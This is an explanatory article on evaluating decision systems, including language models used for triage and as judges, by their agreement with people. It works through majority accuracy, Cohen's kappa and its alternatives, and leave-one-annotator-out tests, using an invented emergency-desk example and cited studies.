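# Scoring decision systems by agreement with people: majority accuracy, kappa, top-k matching and distributional match

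## What does it mean to score a decision system by its agreement with people?

Evaluators often score software that recommends or makes decisions by its agreement with people. They collect cases, find out how people decide them, run the software on the same cases and report how closely the two sets of decisions match. This method is most useful when nobody can look up the right answer. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, for example, and it may never become clear whether a particular patient needed a hospital bed. In such fields, evaluators use the decisions of doctors, crowd workers or survey respondents in place of a known right answer.

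*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 39,375 cases from the emergency department of a university hospital in Thessaloniki. One task was to decide whether each patient needed admission, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the physicians' decisions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The weaker models disagreed with the physicians in opposite directions. Qwen 3 agreed with about 79% of the physicians' admissions but only 57% of their discharges, while ChatGPT-5 Instant agreed with about 85% of the discharges but fewer than a quarter of the admissions.

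Behind any such figure lie two decisions by the evaluator: whose choice counts as the answer, and which formula turns matches into a score.

### Cases, options and human choices

For a single case with a fixed set of options, such as "admit" and "send home", p(j) is the share of people who would pick option j. These shares form the human choice distribution for the case. The majority label, m, is the option with the largest share, even if that share is below half, which can happen with more than two options. The choice of one person drawn at random is h, which equals option j with probability p(j). The system returns a single choice a, a short list of options, or a probability q(j) for each option.

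The evaluator can compare the system's answer a with the majority label m or with one person's answer h, or compare the system's distribution q with the people's distribution p. Suppose seven in ten physicians would admit a certain patient. The answer "admit" is correct against the majority label. Its agreement with a random person is 0.7, the probability that it matches one physician drawn at random. A system does well against the distribution only if it puts about 70% on "admit" and 30% on "send home".

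The available data often limit which comparisons are possible. Hospital records usually hold one decision per patient, so Nedos and colleagues could compare the models only with h. To learn m or p, researchers need several people to decide the same case, and even five or ten people give only an estimate of p.

Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort methods by much the same question in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement among annotators (the people who label data for language software). A method may predict the consensus label, an individual annotator's answers, a group's answers, or the full distribution. A competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) had one task for predicting the distribution and another for predicting the label that a particular annotator, known by an ID, would give. The second task differs from guessing h because a system can learn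 a known individual's habits, whereas it can learn nothing beyond p about a person drawn at random.

Four statistics cover most of what evaluators report:

- Majority accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's choice equals the majority label.
- Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their overall rates of choosing but ignored the case, divided by one minus that same chance agreement.
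- Top-k match counts a match if the human choice appears anywhere among the k options that the system lists.
- Distributional match is the closeness, case by case, between the system's probabilities and the human choice distribution.

### Why people differ on the same case

People can split 70 to 30 on a choice for several reasons, and the statistics can't distinguish between them. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a trained linguist read 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed about whether the text was offensive, and assigned each tweet the most probable reason for the disagreement. The linguist attributed only 12 to carelessness, 503 to ambiguity (mostly irony and other figurative language), and 360 to missing information, such as the rest of a tweet's thread. The linguist attributed the remaining 1,699, about two thirds, to subjectivity,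 meaning differences in the workers' own beliefs or in how much a swear word bothers them.

Those counts are less certain than they look. About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category, and a second linguist who labelled 200 of the tweets agreed with the first only moderately (a kappa of 0.591). The linguists also inferred the reasons from the text, without asking the workers. The researchers attribute the tiny number of careless errors to strict quality control when the tweets were first labelled, so a less carefully labelled dataset would probably have more.

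"Ambiguity" also covers two different problems. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reserves the word for instructions that leave the right answer open, and uses "impossibility" for cases that don't contain enough information to decide. Better instructions fix the first problem, but the second requires better data. When people disagree because their values differ, more information about the case may not resolve the disagreement.

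One way to tell mistakes from firm views is to ask the same person again. People will probably change an answer they gave by mistake and repeat one they firmly believe. Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues argue for this check in *Consistency is Key* (2023). According to Xu and Jurgens, Abercrombie's team found that annotators contradicted themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks. So some of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

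Physicians can differ widely even in high-stakes decisions. *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) studied 2.1 million visits to 105 emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Within the same department, a physician at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6% of patients with chest pain, while one at the 90th percentile admitted 56.6%, after adjustment for factors such as arrival time, age and triage severity. The patients' prior health did not explain the gap, and the patients of physicians who admitted more were no less likely to die afterwards. Coussens and Ly suggest several explanations that their data can't distinguish, including differences in diagnostic skill, tolerance of uncertainty, the threshold for admitting patients at the same risk, and the difficulty of arranging follow-up care.

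Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, tested whether boldness explains how often clinicians admit patients, using attitude questionnaires from 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts. Clinicians with more tolerance of risk admitted slightly fewer patients than their patients' conditions would predict, but the link was weak. Stress from uncertainty, fear of malpractice suits and need for closure showed no significant link. Perhaps the questionnaires measure the wrong thing, but either way a single trait describes little of how a doctor decides.

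### Matching a particular decision-maker

A line of research called decision-maker alignment nevertheless starts from such traits. It aims to build a system that decides as a particular person, or type of person, would. Much of the work belongs to In the Moment, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. DARPA (2022) planned to give difficult scenarios to trusted humans, capture a distribution of their key attributes, and map an algorithm's responses into it. The benchmarks that followed mostly use a simpler scoring rule, with one point for a match and none for a miss.

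*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 medical triage scenarios built around six attributes, including fairness, utilitarianism and risk aversion. Each answer option is labelled high or low for the attribute being tested. In one scenario, six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital where the medic has only an inexperienced assistant. The medic and assistant can treat all six together, which gives everyone a moderate chance of survival (low risk aversion). Or the medic can treat three alone, who then have a high chance, and leave the other three to the assistant, who have a low chance (high risk aversion). The system is given a target, such as "high risk aversion", and scores 1 if it picks an option with that label and 0 otherwise.

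The researcher who wrote each scenario assigned its labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them; medics were not polled. The researchers meant the labels to be obvious, and the field hospital label can be defended. If "moderate" means 50%, "high" 90% and "low" 10%, both options save three soldiers on average, and the outcome of the second varies less. But a reader who thinks of the three soldiers left with the assistant could easily call the first option the cautious one. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later reported "frequent alignment errors" in the set, revised it and expanded it to 200 items that people had verified. A high score on the original set therefore means agreement with an answer key that was itself partly in dispute.

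Without any target in its instructions, Llama 2 13B scored 49.4% against the high labels and 50.6% against the low ones. The evaluators score the same answers against both sets of labels, so the two scores add up to 100% and average 50% whatever the model's leanings are. For the same reason, *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), which reused the scenarios with newer models, reported exactly 50% for models without a target in 23 of 24 combinations of model and attribute. When Hu and colleagues described the target attribute in the prompt, Llama 2 13B's scores rose to 79.6% (high) and 76.1% (low). The scores reached 83.0% and 86.4% when the researchers sampled the model ten times, five with the target prompt and five with its opposite, and subtracted the opposite votes.

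*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of score. It defines three fictional target persons: Alex, who avoids risk, Chad, who welcomes it, and Brie, who is halfway between them. For each of 1,000 test questions, a system chose one of four options on a target's behalf and scored 1 if it matched that target's decision and 0 if it didn't. Each target is just a number for risk tolerance (0 for Alex, 0.5 for Brie and 1 for Chad), and a neural network estimated how much risk tolerance each option implies. The average scores were almost equal, at 0.892 for an older kind of program that looks up similar past cases, 0.892 for GPT-4 and 0.895 for GPT-5. These averages don't show that the language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad but less accurate for Brie, where the older program did better.

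There is some evidence that people care about this sort of match. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues showed 64 military medical staff decisions made by differently aligned systems. Participants trusted a decision-maker more when its decisions were closer to their own, though the correlation was modest (about 0.22). When they had to choose between delegating to a system aligned to several of their attributes and delegating to an unaligned one, they chose the aligned system 85% of the time. In *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory describes related trials it ran in October 2025, in which participants learned only afterwards that an AI had made the decisions. Willingness to delegate is useful to know about, but a medic may also trust a system because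 it shares the medic's mistakes.

### When the score becomes the goal

Once a score matters, developers optimize for it. They train systems on human decisions like those in the test, keep the prompt that scores best, choose between models by the same score, and publish the comparisons that came out well. The effect can be large. Chen and colleagues raised GPT-4o from 55% to 79% on their triage items by changing only the procedure around the model. That may well be real progress, but the score alone can't show it. The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's work on monetary policy, where patterns in the data often broke down after policymakers began to rely on them, and credits Strathern with the familiar wording. *Preventing the Collapse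 of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists selection alone as one of the mechanisms, alongside causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. "Gaming" therefore means raising a score without improving the quality it was meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that not every proxy turns harmful under optimization. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), picking the top scorer still works if exceptionally good systems are more common than exceptionally misleading scores. As such scores become more common, further selection stops helping and eventually does harm.

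### One desk, 100 cases, four policies

The effect of optimizing a system for a statistic depends on which behaviour the statistic rewards. In an invented example, an emergency department desk decides "admit" or "send home" for 100 cases. In 70 of them, 10% of people would admit the patient. In the other 30, 60% would. The majority label is "send home" for the 70 and "admit" for the 30, and the overall human rate of admission is 25%, since 70 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.60 = 25. The example doesn't specify which patients needed a bed.

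Four simple policies could run the desk:

| Policy | In the 70 cases | In the 30 cases | Expected admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | always sends home | always sends home | 0 |
| Majority follower | always sends home | always admits | 30 |
| Human-like sampler | admits with probability 10% | admits with probability 60% | 25 |
| Rate matcher | admits with probability 25% | admits with probability 25% | 25 |

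The constant policy and the rate matcher use no information about the patient. The majority follower and the human-like sampler require information about how people would decide each case, which a real system would have to learn.

Two systems can admit the same number of patients but choose very different ones. The human-like sampler and the rate matcher both admit 25 patients on average, but 18 of the sampler's admissions are among the 30 cases where most people would admit, compared with 7.5 of the rate matcher's. The majority follower admits five more patients than people would. It admits 12 more among those 30 cases, because it always admits when 60% of people would, and 7 fewer among the other 70, because it never admits when only 10% would.

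## What behaviour does agreement with the majority reward?

Agreement scores favour the majority follower over the human-like sampler, although both use the same information about people's choices. A short calculation shows why.

Take a single case, in which people choose option k with probability p(k) and the system with probability q(k). If the two choose independently, both land on option k with probability q(k) × p(k). The chance that they agree at all is the sum over the options:

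agreement with a random person = q(1)p(1) + q(2)p(2) + … = Σ q(k)p(k)

The system's probabilities add up to one, so this sum is an average of the people's shares, weighted by how often the system picks each option. That average can't exceed the largest share, so the best possible score is the share of the most popular option, which a system gets by choosing that option every time. A system that picks each option as often as people do, with q(k) equal to p(k), scores only Σ p(k)², which is also how often two randomly chosen people agree. For the patient whom seven in ten physicians would admit, always answering "admit" scores 70%, while answering "admit" 70% of the time scores 58% (0.7² + 0.3²).

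With two options, the gap between these scores is (1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the share of people who choose the more popular option. The gap is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when three quarters of them choose the same option. A developer can raise the expected score by shifting any amount of probability from a less popular option to a more popular one.

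Majority accuracy favours the same behaviour more strongly. The system's expected score on a case is q(m), the probability that it gives the majority label, so a system that always gives that label scores 100%. A person drawn at random would score only p(m) on average.

The four policies at the emergency desk score as follows:

| Policy | Agreement with a random person | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
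| Majority follower | 81% | 100% |
| Constant policy | 75% | 70% |
| Human-like sampler | 73% | 81% |
| Rate matcher | 62.5% | 60% |

The majority follower matches a random person in 90% of the 70 cases and 60% of the other 30, which gives 63 + 18 = 81 expected matches out of 100. The human-like sampler matches in 82% of the 70 (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% of the 30 (0.6² + 0.4²), which gives 57.4 + 15.6 = 73.

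On agreement with a random person, the constant policy beats the human-like sampler by two points, even though it sends home all 30 patients whom most people would admit. It gains more on the 70 easy cases than it loses on the 30 others. Majority accuracy puts these two policies in the opposite order, but it can also flatter a constant policy when one answer is rare. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, mention a set of 24,000 tweets of which most coders labelled only 5% as hate speech. A filter that never flagged anything would have a majority accuracy of 95% there. (Kappa would give it no credit.)

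### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

Developers sometimes report that a system agrees with people more than people agree with each other. A system can achieve this without superior judgment, just by giving the popular answer often enough. At the desk, two people agree 73% of the time, while the majority follower agrees with a person 81% of the time and even the constant policy does so 75% of the time. Without known right answers, these figures can't show who decides better.

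When researchers were starting to use language models to judge other models' answers, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. Six chatbots answered 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 and 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and either picked the better one or declared a tie. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two humans agreed on 81%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 66% of comparisons in both turns, while two humans agreed on 63% in the first turn and 67% in the second.

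In an appendix to the same paper, Zheng and colleagues explain how such a gap can arise. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a GPT-4 vote for A matches two of the three people. They therefore measured how often the majority vote matches an individual's vote, and treated the result as the upper limit for GPT-4. It was 90% for the first turn and 91% for the second, so GPT-4's 85% was about halfway between an individual person's score and the limit.

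The formula gives a similar limit from the 81% alone. If two people agree on 81% of questions with two options, the more popular option's average share must be between 81% and 89%. It is 89% if every question divides people in the same proportion, and 81% if people are unanimous on some questions and evenly divided on the rest. The measured 90% is slightly above this range, probably because each person's own vote counts towards the majority they are compared with.

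Picking the answer that most people will prefer takes skill, but whether GPT-4 judged better than a single person is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed. When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. But only the people saw the other side's explanation, so some of those changes may reflect persuasive writing. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when it first worked out its own answer and could refer to it while grading.

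Later comparisons show the same pattern with newer models. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several models checked whether chatbot responses to 101 tasks met each criterion on a list. The model o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.603 with the experts, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. The experts were slightly ahead on macro F1, which averages performance on the "met" and "not met" verdicts, at 0.813 against 0.801. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheap and called the agreement "on par", which seems to be the strongest claim these numbers can support.

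The comparison also depends on how carefully the people work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used three human coders who had no training, no trial round and no discussion of their differences, and it cautions that a trained team would probably agree more. Careless errors widen the gap in the machine's favour, because both people in a pair can make them, whereas only the person can when the other member of the pair is a system that is always correct. If people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, two of them agree 82% of the time, and such a system agrees with one of them 90% of the time. At 80% correct, the figures are 68% and 80%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 12 although the system hasn't changed.

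### Where the agreement comes from

An overall average can also hide mistakes on cases that people find clear. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for such mistakes by sorting cases according to how much the human labellers agreed. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people had labelled each pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers sampled 20 answers per pair from Claude 3 Sonnet and took the most common one.

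On one half of this dataset, about 10,000 pairs, people scored 0.70 with each other on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters. The model scored 0.72 with the human majority, so it looked at least as good as a person. But all five people agreed on 58% of the pairs, and the model gave a different answer on about one in nine of those. On SNLI, a similar dataset, it missed one in five unanimous answers.

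Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create an illusion that machines approximate the majority. Their evidence supports this only in part, because they grouped the pairs by how much people agreed, which made some reversal between the groups inevitable. People agreed perfectly on the unanimous pairs by definition, so no system could have beaten them there. In the most contested group, people's alpha with each other was close to zero (0.04), so the model's 0.37 with the majority looked good by comparison.

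The missed unanimous answers are better evidence, because close calls and differences in values can hardly explain them, and a system that always followed the majority would have missed none. The study doesn't establish how often current models make these mistakes, because the researchers used models from 2024 and didn't tune the prompts.

The same team reanalysed part of the MT-Bench data, using comparisons with at least three human votes. Across the three chatbot pairings in their main results, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict in 40 of the 51 comparisons where the vote was unanimous. It agreed with the majority in 39 of the 59 where the vote was split, with roughly two thirds of the votes going to the majority. These numbers are small, but they suggest that GPT-4 did not reliably follow the majority, even when the human voters all agreed.

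In a simulation, a labeller that answered at random seemed to agree with people better than they agreed with each other once enough of the cases were contested. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer matches one of them, so random answers score 50% on those cases while the people score zero. Random answers score higher overall only if the people disagree on more than half of all cases. That shouldn't happen in a large, unselected set. If p(k) is the share of people who choose option k, two random people agree with probability Σ p(k)², which is never below 1/K for K options, and guessing evenly among the options matches a random person 1/K of the time. But an evaluator can easily create a set with that much disagreement by keeping only the difficult cases.

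### Scoring against individuals

Majority accuracy does not measure how many people disagree with the majority. The majority follower at the desk scores 100%, although a randomly chosen person would object to 19 of its 100 decisions. Gordon and colleagues wanted a score that reflected such objections, for tasks like removing toxic comments, where a platform has to make one decision that many users may dislike.

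Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, first separates firm opinions from slips. An annotator's "primary label" is the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item repeatedly. The researchers use questions that annotators answered more than once to estimate how often a recorded label differs from the primary one. Where a dataset has no repeats, they approximate the rate from patterns in the table of items and annotations. They then remove the estimated slips and compare each of the classifier's decisions with every annotator's primary label.

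The correction can be large. On a popular test of toxic comment detection, the reported ROC AUC was 0.95. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a classifier that predicted every aggregated label correctly would score only 0.73 against individual people's labels. On image recognition and similar tasks, where people mostly agree, the correction barely changed the scores.

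At the desk, rescoring against individuals lowers the majority follower's score from 100% to 81%. If 5% of people's answers were slips, removing them would raise the score to about 84%, since some of the apparent objections were mistakes. The majority follower would still score highest of the four policies. The new score shows how many people disagree with a decision, but a developer who optimizes for it will still build a system that gives the most popular answer.

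### Comparing the system with a left-out person

Scoring a system and a person against the same other people is a fairer way to compare them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this comparison in a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases.

1. Set one annotator aside.
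2. For each case, find the share of the remaining annotators that the model matches, and the share that the left-out annotator matches.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's figure, because human work costs more. The recommended values are 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Then test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
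5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

With votes of A, A and B, a model that votes A ties with each of the two people who chose A and beats the one who chose B. Disagreement among people doesn't in itself favour the model, because the left-out person is scored against the same divided panel. A model that sampled its answers the way people do would score the same as the left-out person on average, and the allowance would let it pass with enough cases.

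Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed with some style of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, so it would have passed the older comparison. Yet with the basic prompt it beat none of the three experts. That doesn't prove it was worse than them. Each expert had judged only about 80 comparisons, and a model also fails when there are too few data to show that it is good enough. Results could also vary within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

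In an analysis of four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The recommended values lie between the two, so whether a model passes depends partly on how much accuracy the researchers will give up for cheaper labels.

The test also still rewards following the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of answers, a model that always gives the annotators' majority vote does at least as well as the left-out annotator on every case. The two tie if that annotator voted with the majority. Otherwise, leaving the annotator out takes a vote only from the minority answer, so the model scores higher.

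A constant policy can also pass. Suppose three physicians decide every case at the desk. The policy of sending everyone home beats the left-out physician in 8.55% of cases, loses in 6.55% and ties in the rest, so with 100 cases and the allowance for experts it would usually pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In one of their tasks, rating summaries for consistency with the original article, the majority rating was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the summaries, and a model that always answered 5 would pass. They propose weighting the cases so that each majority answer has the same total weight. At the desk, the constant policy would then be 7.4 points behind the left-out physician, still well within the 20 points allowed for experts.

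*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to the original test and doesn't need the same people to label all the cases. It repeatedly draws at least three human answers per case, replaces one of them with the model's answer and checks whether the panel still agrees about as well as before. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and by default lets disagreement rise by at most 10%. Across 20 datasets, the 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

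In many of the passing cases, panel members agreed with each other more when the model was on the panel than when it had only people. The formula predicts this for a model that usually gives the popular answer. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest testing each group separately when its views matter.

### When the majority label is the right target

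Majority accuracy is the right measure when each case has one correct answer and people's errors are independent. If each person is also right more often than not, combining their votes cancels out mistakes. For example, when each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of three people is right 78% of the time and the majority of five is right 84% of the time. Wallace, Cai and colleagues, who propose a different method for subjective tasks, describe majority voting as optimal when the annotators are unbiased experts in the field. Gordon and colleagues also accept a single label for questions such as whether a picture contains a cat.

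An evaluator can't tell from agreement figures whether these conditions hold. If people are right 70% of the time, a system that is always right agrees with a random person 70% of the time, and two people agree 58% of the time. The figures are the same for the patient whom seven in ten physicians would admit, where the 70% may reflect only a common attitude to risk. To distinguish a system that corrects human errors from one that merely sides with the majority, the evaluator needs evidence other than the votes, such as what later happened to the patients.

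Recordings of acted emotions provide such evidence, because the researchers know which emotion each speaker was asked to perform. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, analysed 6,902 Italian clips, each judged by five listeners who chose among seven emotions. Individual listeners named the intended emotion 66.4% of the time, while the most common answer of the five was right for 79.1% of the clips. Voting would have helped more if the listeners' errors had been independent. If every listener also had a 66.4% chance of being right on every clip, and the errors fell evenly over the other six emotions, the most common answer would be right about 92% of the time. But some clips were harder than others, and listeners tended to make the same mistakes, such as confusing fear with sadness or joy with surprise.

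Larger majorities were more reliable. All 1,792 unanimous verdicts matched the intended emotion, but answers that won outright with only two of five votes matched it less than half the time. Models trained to predict the listeners' most common answer showed a similar pattern, with about 92% accuracy on unanimous clips and 44% on clips where one answer won outright with less than 60% of the vote. A miss on a clip with such a small winning share means little, since five other listeners might well have produced a different label. Majority accuracy counts it the same as a miss on a unanimous clip, so it helps to report the score separately for large and small majorities.

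## What does correcting for chance fix, and what does it distort?

A desk that sends every patient home agrees with a random person 75% of the time, simply because people rarely admit. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this kind of credit. With A for the observed agreement and E for the chance agreement, the formula is:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value the numerator could take. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

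For the majority follower at the emergency desk, the expected results of 100 comparisons with a random person are as follows:

| | Person admits | Person sends home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System admits | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| System sends home | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two agree in 18 + 63 = 81 cases. If they ignored the patients but kept their overall rates, both would admit in 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of cases and both would send home in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 60%, and kappa is (0.81 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.525. The same calculation for all four policies gives:

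| Policy | Agreement with a random person | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority follower | 81% | 60% | 0.525 |
| Human-like sampler | 73% | 62.5% | 0.28 |
| Constant policy | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Rate matcher | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |

Any policy that ignores the patient has an expected agreement equal to the chance agreement, so both such policies score zero. The human-like sampler now beats the constant policy, which it didn't do on raw agreement.

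The majority follower keeps its advantage under kappa, scoring almost twice as high as the sampler. The sampler's 0.28 is also the kappa between two randomly chosen people, so a system can still agree with people more than they agree with each other, as o4-mini did on PRBench.

No policy at this desk can reach a kappa above 0.525 against a random person. A common rule of thumb would call that "moderate", even though the majority follower has complete information about how people decide these cases. This makes the kappa of 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Thessaloniki hard to interpret. One recorded decision per patient is not enough to determine how high a kappa with a single physician could go.

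### When one answer is rare

Two sets of cases can have the same raw agreement but very different kappa values. Each row below shows the four cells of an invented two-by-two table in which the system and the person agree on 90 of 100 cases.

| Share each rater admits | Both admit | Only the system admits | Only the person admits | Both send home | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
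| 50% | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

When nearly all answers are the same, chance agreement is close to 100%, so a few disagreements are enough to push kappa to zero or below. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) traces discussion of this "kappa paradox" to Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990).

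An extreme case comes from RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer is better. Its standard setup for judges that write out a verdict puts the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "first". A judge that picks the first answer 95% of the time has 95% agreement, but its chance agreement is also 95%. Kappa is therefore zero for every judge, however good. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shuffled the order of the answers, and 21 judges then had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

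The base rate also affects how the same system scores in different places. Suppose the majority follower moves to a hospital where 90 of every 100 patients are of the kind that 10% of people would admit and the other 10 are of the kind that 60% would admit. It treats each kind of patient exactly as before, but its agreement with a random person rises from 81% to 87% while its kappa falls from 0.525 to 0.41.

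Critics and defenders of kappa disagree about whether this is a fault. In the defenders' favour, both raters sent home 85 of the patients in the table's second row, and most of those were probably easy. The system admitted only five of the ten patients whom the person admitted. A kappa of 0.44 therefore describes how well the system picks out patients who people think need a bed better than 90% agreement does. The critics reply that a clinician cannot learn from kappa how often two colleagues will agree, and that comparing kappa between hospitals confuses the quality of the decisions with the mix of patients. Both points are right, and they suggest using kappa only to compare systems on the same cases.

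Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, argue that it isn't safe even for that. They review work on both sides, including some that defends kappa as better than raw agreement if readers also look at how often each rater chose each option. Their own argument is that a classifier can get worse on the same task while its kappa rises. In a small version of one of their examples, a classifier that is right in 2 of 8 cases, with five of its six errors in the same direction, has a kappa of −0.20. If it makes 95 more errors in that direction, so that it is right in 2 of 103 cases, its kappa rises to −0.02. The correlation coefficient that Delgado and Tibau prefer falls from −0.33 to −0.49.

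This defect is real but matters little in practice. In all of their two-option examples, kappa rises with more errors only where it is already below zero, meaning the classifier does worse than chance. A developer would notice that, or could reverse the classifier's answers.

A related effect, which Delgado and Tibau call the bias paradox, does occur when kappa is above zero. For a given level of agreement, kappa tends to be higher when the two raters choose the options at different rates. Suppose a person admits 25 of 100 patients and the system agrees with 70 of the person's decisions. If the system also admits 25, including ten of the person's, kappa is 0.20. If it admits 55, including all 25 of the person's, agreement is still 70% but kappa is 0.43. The extra admissions make the system's rates less like the person's, which lowers the chance agreement from 62.5% to 47.5%.

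### Other definitions of chance

Most alternatives to kappa keep the formula (A − E) / (1 − E) and change only E. For two options, q denotes the average of the two raters' admission rates.

- Scott's pi assumes that both raters have the same underlying rates, so E is q² + (1 − q)².
- Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea with a correction for small samples, and it also allows for missing answers and ordered scales.
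- Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, sets E to 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when the answers are evenly balanced and falls towards zero as one answer takes over, whereas chance agreement under kappa rises.
- Prevalence-adjusted kappa fixes E at 50% for two options, whatever the raters do, which makes the score 2A − 1.

The desk shows how much depends on the choice:

| Policy | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | Gwet's AC1 | Prevalence-adjusted kappa |
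|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority follower | 0.525 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Human-like sampler | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Constant policy | 0 | −0.14 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Rate matcher | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

AC1 and the prevalence-adjusted kappa avoid the paradox of low scores despite high agreement. In the table of rare admissions above, AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.89 as admissions become rarer, and the adjusted kappa stays at 0.80. But both measures again rank the constant policy above the human-like sampler, and on AC1 the constant policy almost ties with the majority follower (0.680 against 0.684). An evaluator who switches to AC1 because kappa looks too low largely gives up kappa's protection against constant answers. The adjusted kappa is raw agreement on a different scale, so the two always rank systems the same way.

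Fixing chance at 50% makes sense when the test's design guarantees it. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measures whether people prefer chatbot answers with a certain trait, such as being more confident. An AI annotator sees each pair of answers in random order and picks the one that shows more of the trait. Even if the human always picked the first answer, a choice unrelated to the trait would match the human's half the time. The estimate of chance in Cohen's formula varies a little with the sample, so the paper uses the known 50% instead. At the emergency desk, "admit" and "send home" aren't shuffled, so this argument doesn't apply.

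The dispute between kappa and pi is about whether a difference in overall rates should count against a system. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues used kappa in an early version of *Judging the Judges* (2024) but later replaced it with pi. They objected that Cohen's chance agreement adjusts for the average difference between raters, which is part of what an evaluator wants to measure. For example, the constant policy has a pi of −0.14 because it never admits, while people admit a quarter of the time. In practice the two coefficients are usually close. Norman and colleagues report both kappa and alpha for 21 judges on three benchmarks, and the two never differ by much more than three points.

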